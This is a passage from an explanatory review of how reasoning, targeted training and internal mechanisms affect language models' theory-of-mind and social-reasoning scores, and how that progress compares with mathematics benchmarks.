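Reasoning helped on ToMBench, slightly hurt on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. More reasoning could also lower scores. On HiToM, o3 scored 84% at its lowest effort setting and 69% at its highest. Gong and colleagues argue that social questions offer few intermediate results to check, so a model that keeps reasoning may abandon a correct answer.

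Alternatively, some of R1's answers on HiToM may have reached the length limit before they were finished. Where they could, the researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens (the chunks in which models read and write), or roughly 8,000 characters of English, and R1's errors peaked at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. When the researchers made Qwen3-8B stop thinking after 1,500 tokens and answer, its HiToM score rose from 48% to 71%, which fits either explanation. Running the same models on long mathematics problems with the same limit would help to tell the two explanations apart.

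De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories with small changes like Ullman's and gave them to Claude with reasoning on and off. Going by their published scores, Claude earned 71% of the available points with reasoning and 50% without. There were only 14 items, and Claude failed the same four with or without reasoning. Those four depended on picturing the scene. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, without giving it a new kind of social understanding.

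Reasoning may be less useful for talking to people than for answering questions about them. In Huang, Zhao and Gao's *SI-Bench* (2025), eight models replied to difficult messages from real online conversations, either directly or after writing an analysis of the other person's motives and feelings. For every model, annotators preferred the direct reply more often. They also preferred the human expert's direct replies, and the expert was a psychology graduate, so requiring the analysis may make anyone's reply sound stiff. However, three of the models got higher average ratings with the analysis.

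Plastic Labs found a similar drawback in early 2025, when it had models pick the real next message in 123 snippets of its staff's chats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower with reasoning on than off. But the same model had written the false options, and the company says several reasoning models scored well below chance. Even a model with no social understanding should score near chance, so something about the false options or the scoring may have affected the results.

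### Training directly on social tasks

Developers can apply reinforcement learning to social questions that have definite answers. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tried this with a small Qwen model and several theory-of-mind tests. The model improved greatly on the tests it trained on. On OpenToM, which was not used in training, the trained versions scored 57–62%, while the original model scored 59% when it reasoned step by step.

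The model's scores suggest that it had learned a trick. After training on HiToM questions with up to three levels of belief, it scored 73% on the simplest questions and 94% on four-level questions, which it had never trained on. Someone who had learned to track beliefs should find the four-level questions harder.

Other attempts have gone better. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write if-then rules connecting what a character perceives with what the character does, which addresses the kind of failure seen with Mary and the mouldy Pringles. The training improved results on four tests, and the larger models' rules also helped GPT-4o mini. *ZenGen* combined worked examples, a stronger model's guidance and reinforcement learning with detailed grading criteria. Its 27-billion-parameter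 model had the highest average score on five social tests of all the models compared. So targeted training can raise social scores without a larger model, as we would expect if abilities improve partly because developers work on them.

Social practice may also improve other skills. *MARO* (2026) reports that training models in simulated social interaction improved their mathematics and instruction following, with larger gains from more complex settings. This resembles Humphrey's idea that social life exercises general intelligence. However, any complex game might have the same effect, and a comparison with equally complex non-social games would test that.

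### Are there social parts inside a model?

Test scores can't show whether a model uses the same internal processes to reason about people and objects. Researchers can investigate this by reading the model's internal signals, then altering them to see which answers change.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how a language model tracks characters' beliefs in stories where two characters each change an object, sometimes without the other knowing. The model gives each character, object and state an internal label that records its order in the story. When asked what a character believes, the model uses these labels to find the matching state, then retrieves the word for it. If one character can see the other, the model does a further lookup to update the observer's beliefs with what the other character did.

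This method does track beliefs, since it keeps what each character knows separate. But most of its steps store and look up information, and could also find which tool is in which drawer. Only the lookup for who can see whom seems particularly social.

The 2026 review *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study of two small models. The researchers could read both what was true and what a character believed from the models' attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another. Altering these signals changed the models' answers, even on tasks other than the one used to find them. The signals for what was true were fairly stable, but those for the character's belief shifted with wording that shouldn't have mattered. This may be why small changes to a story can disrupt a model's answers about beliefs.

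*Mechanist* (2026) studies how models separate beliefs from facts. If James wrongly believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may repeat his mistake when asked where the final is, or give the true location when asked what he believes. The researchers found attention heads that help prevent these errors. During training, the models' ability to handle beliefs grew in step with the effect of switching those heads off.

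That is good evidence that the heads matter for reasoning about beliefs, but they might do the same job for anything that can be wrong. An out-of-date map can show a bridge that has since collapsed, and a map has no mind. Researchers could switch off the heads and compare:

social specificity = loss of accuracy about mistaken people − loss of accuracy about mistaken maps

If accuracy fell by 30 percentage points for both people and maps, the heads would be keeping track of conflicting information in general. If it fell by 30 points for people and 2 for maps, the heads would look much more specific to social reasoning. The findings so far don't settle which is closer to the truth.

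### Has mathematics overtaken social skill?

Progress outside the social domain has been extremely fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model can complete it with a 50% success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

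Mathematics has moved at least as quickly. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* AI has also solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. In December, Anthropic published a counterexample by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

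In mid-2025, models already matched most people on many written social tests but failed nearly all Tier 4 mathematics problems. Most adults would fail nearly all of those problems too, so on a fair scale, models' social ability may never have been ahead of their mathematical ability. Even if it was, models now have a stronger record against human experts in mathematics. The nearest social equivalent is beating champion debaters at persuasion by text, which models did largely by supplying facts quickly.

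Progress in social reasoning is harder to measure because models already score near the maximum on many of the tests. In *ZenGen*'s comparison, at least one model scored 90% or more on about half of the abilities in ToMBench. On SoMBench, the best model scored 72% overall, and scores were below 90% on all 17 main abilities. SoMBench can therefore still measure improvement, but its lower scores don't show that models are bad at social reasoning, because the researchers kept questions that were difficult for models.

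Some of that room for improvement may also come from the question format. Across 20 models, the average score was 94% on questions with one correct option and 56% on questions that required selecting every correct option. These figures may be unreliable, because the averages for the four formats imply an overall average of about 69%, while the models' overall scores average at most about 61%. But if the gap between formats is roughly right, a model could gain many points by getting better at multiple-answer questions, without understanding people any better.

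Scores on a social test can rise quickly when there is enough room for improvement. In the household robot tests by Kim and colleagues, success rose from 24% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 84% for GPT-6 Astra. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures), the robot score rose by 2.8 in a little over two years, while the FrontierMath Tier 4 score rose faster, by about 6.6 in 14 months.

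Mathematics improved much faster in this comparison. Wu and colleagues' finding that models' everyday judgments became only slightly more like people's over two years is also consistent with slower social progress. But Tier 4 is among the most dramatic examples of recent progress, and social skill might have seemed to grow quickly if it had been compared with counting objects in pictures. The robot score also partly reflects skill at operating the robot, so understanding of people may have grown more slowly than the 2.8 suggests.
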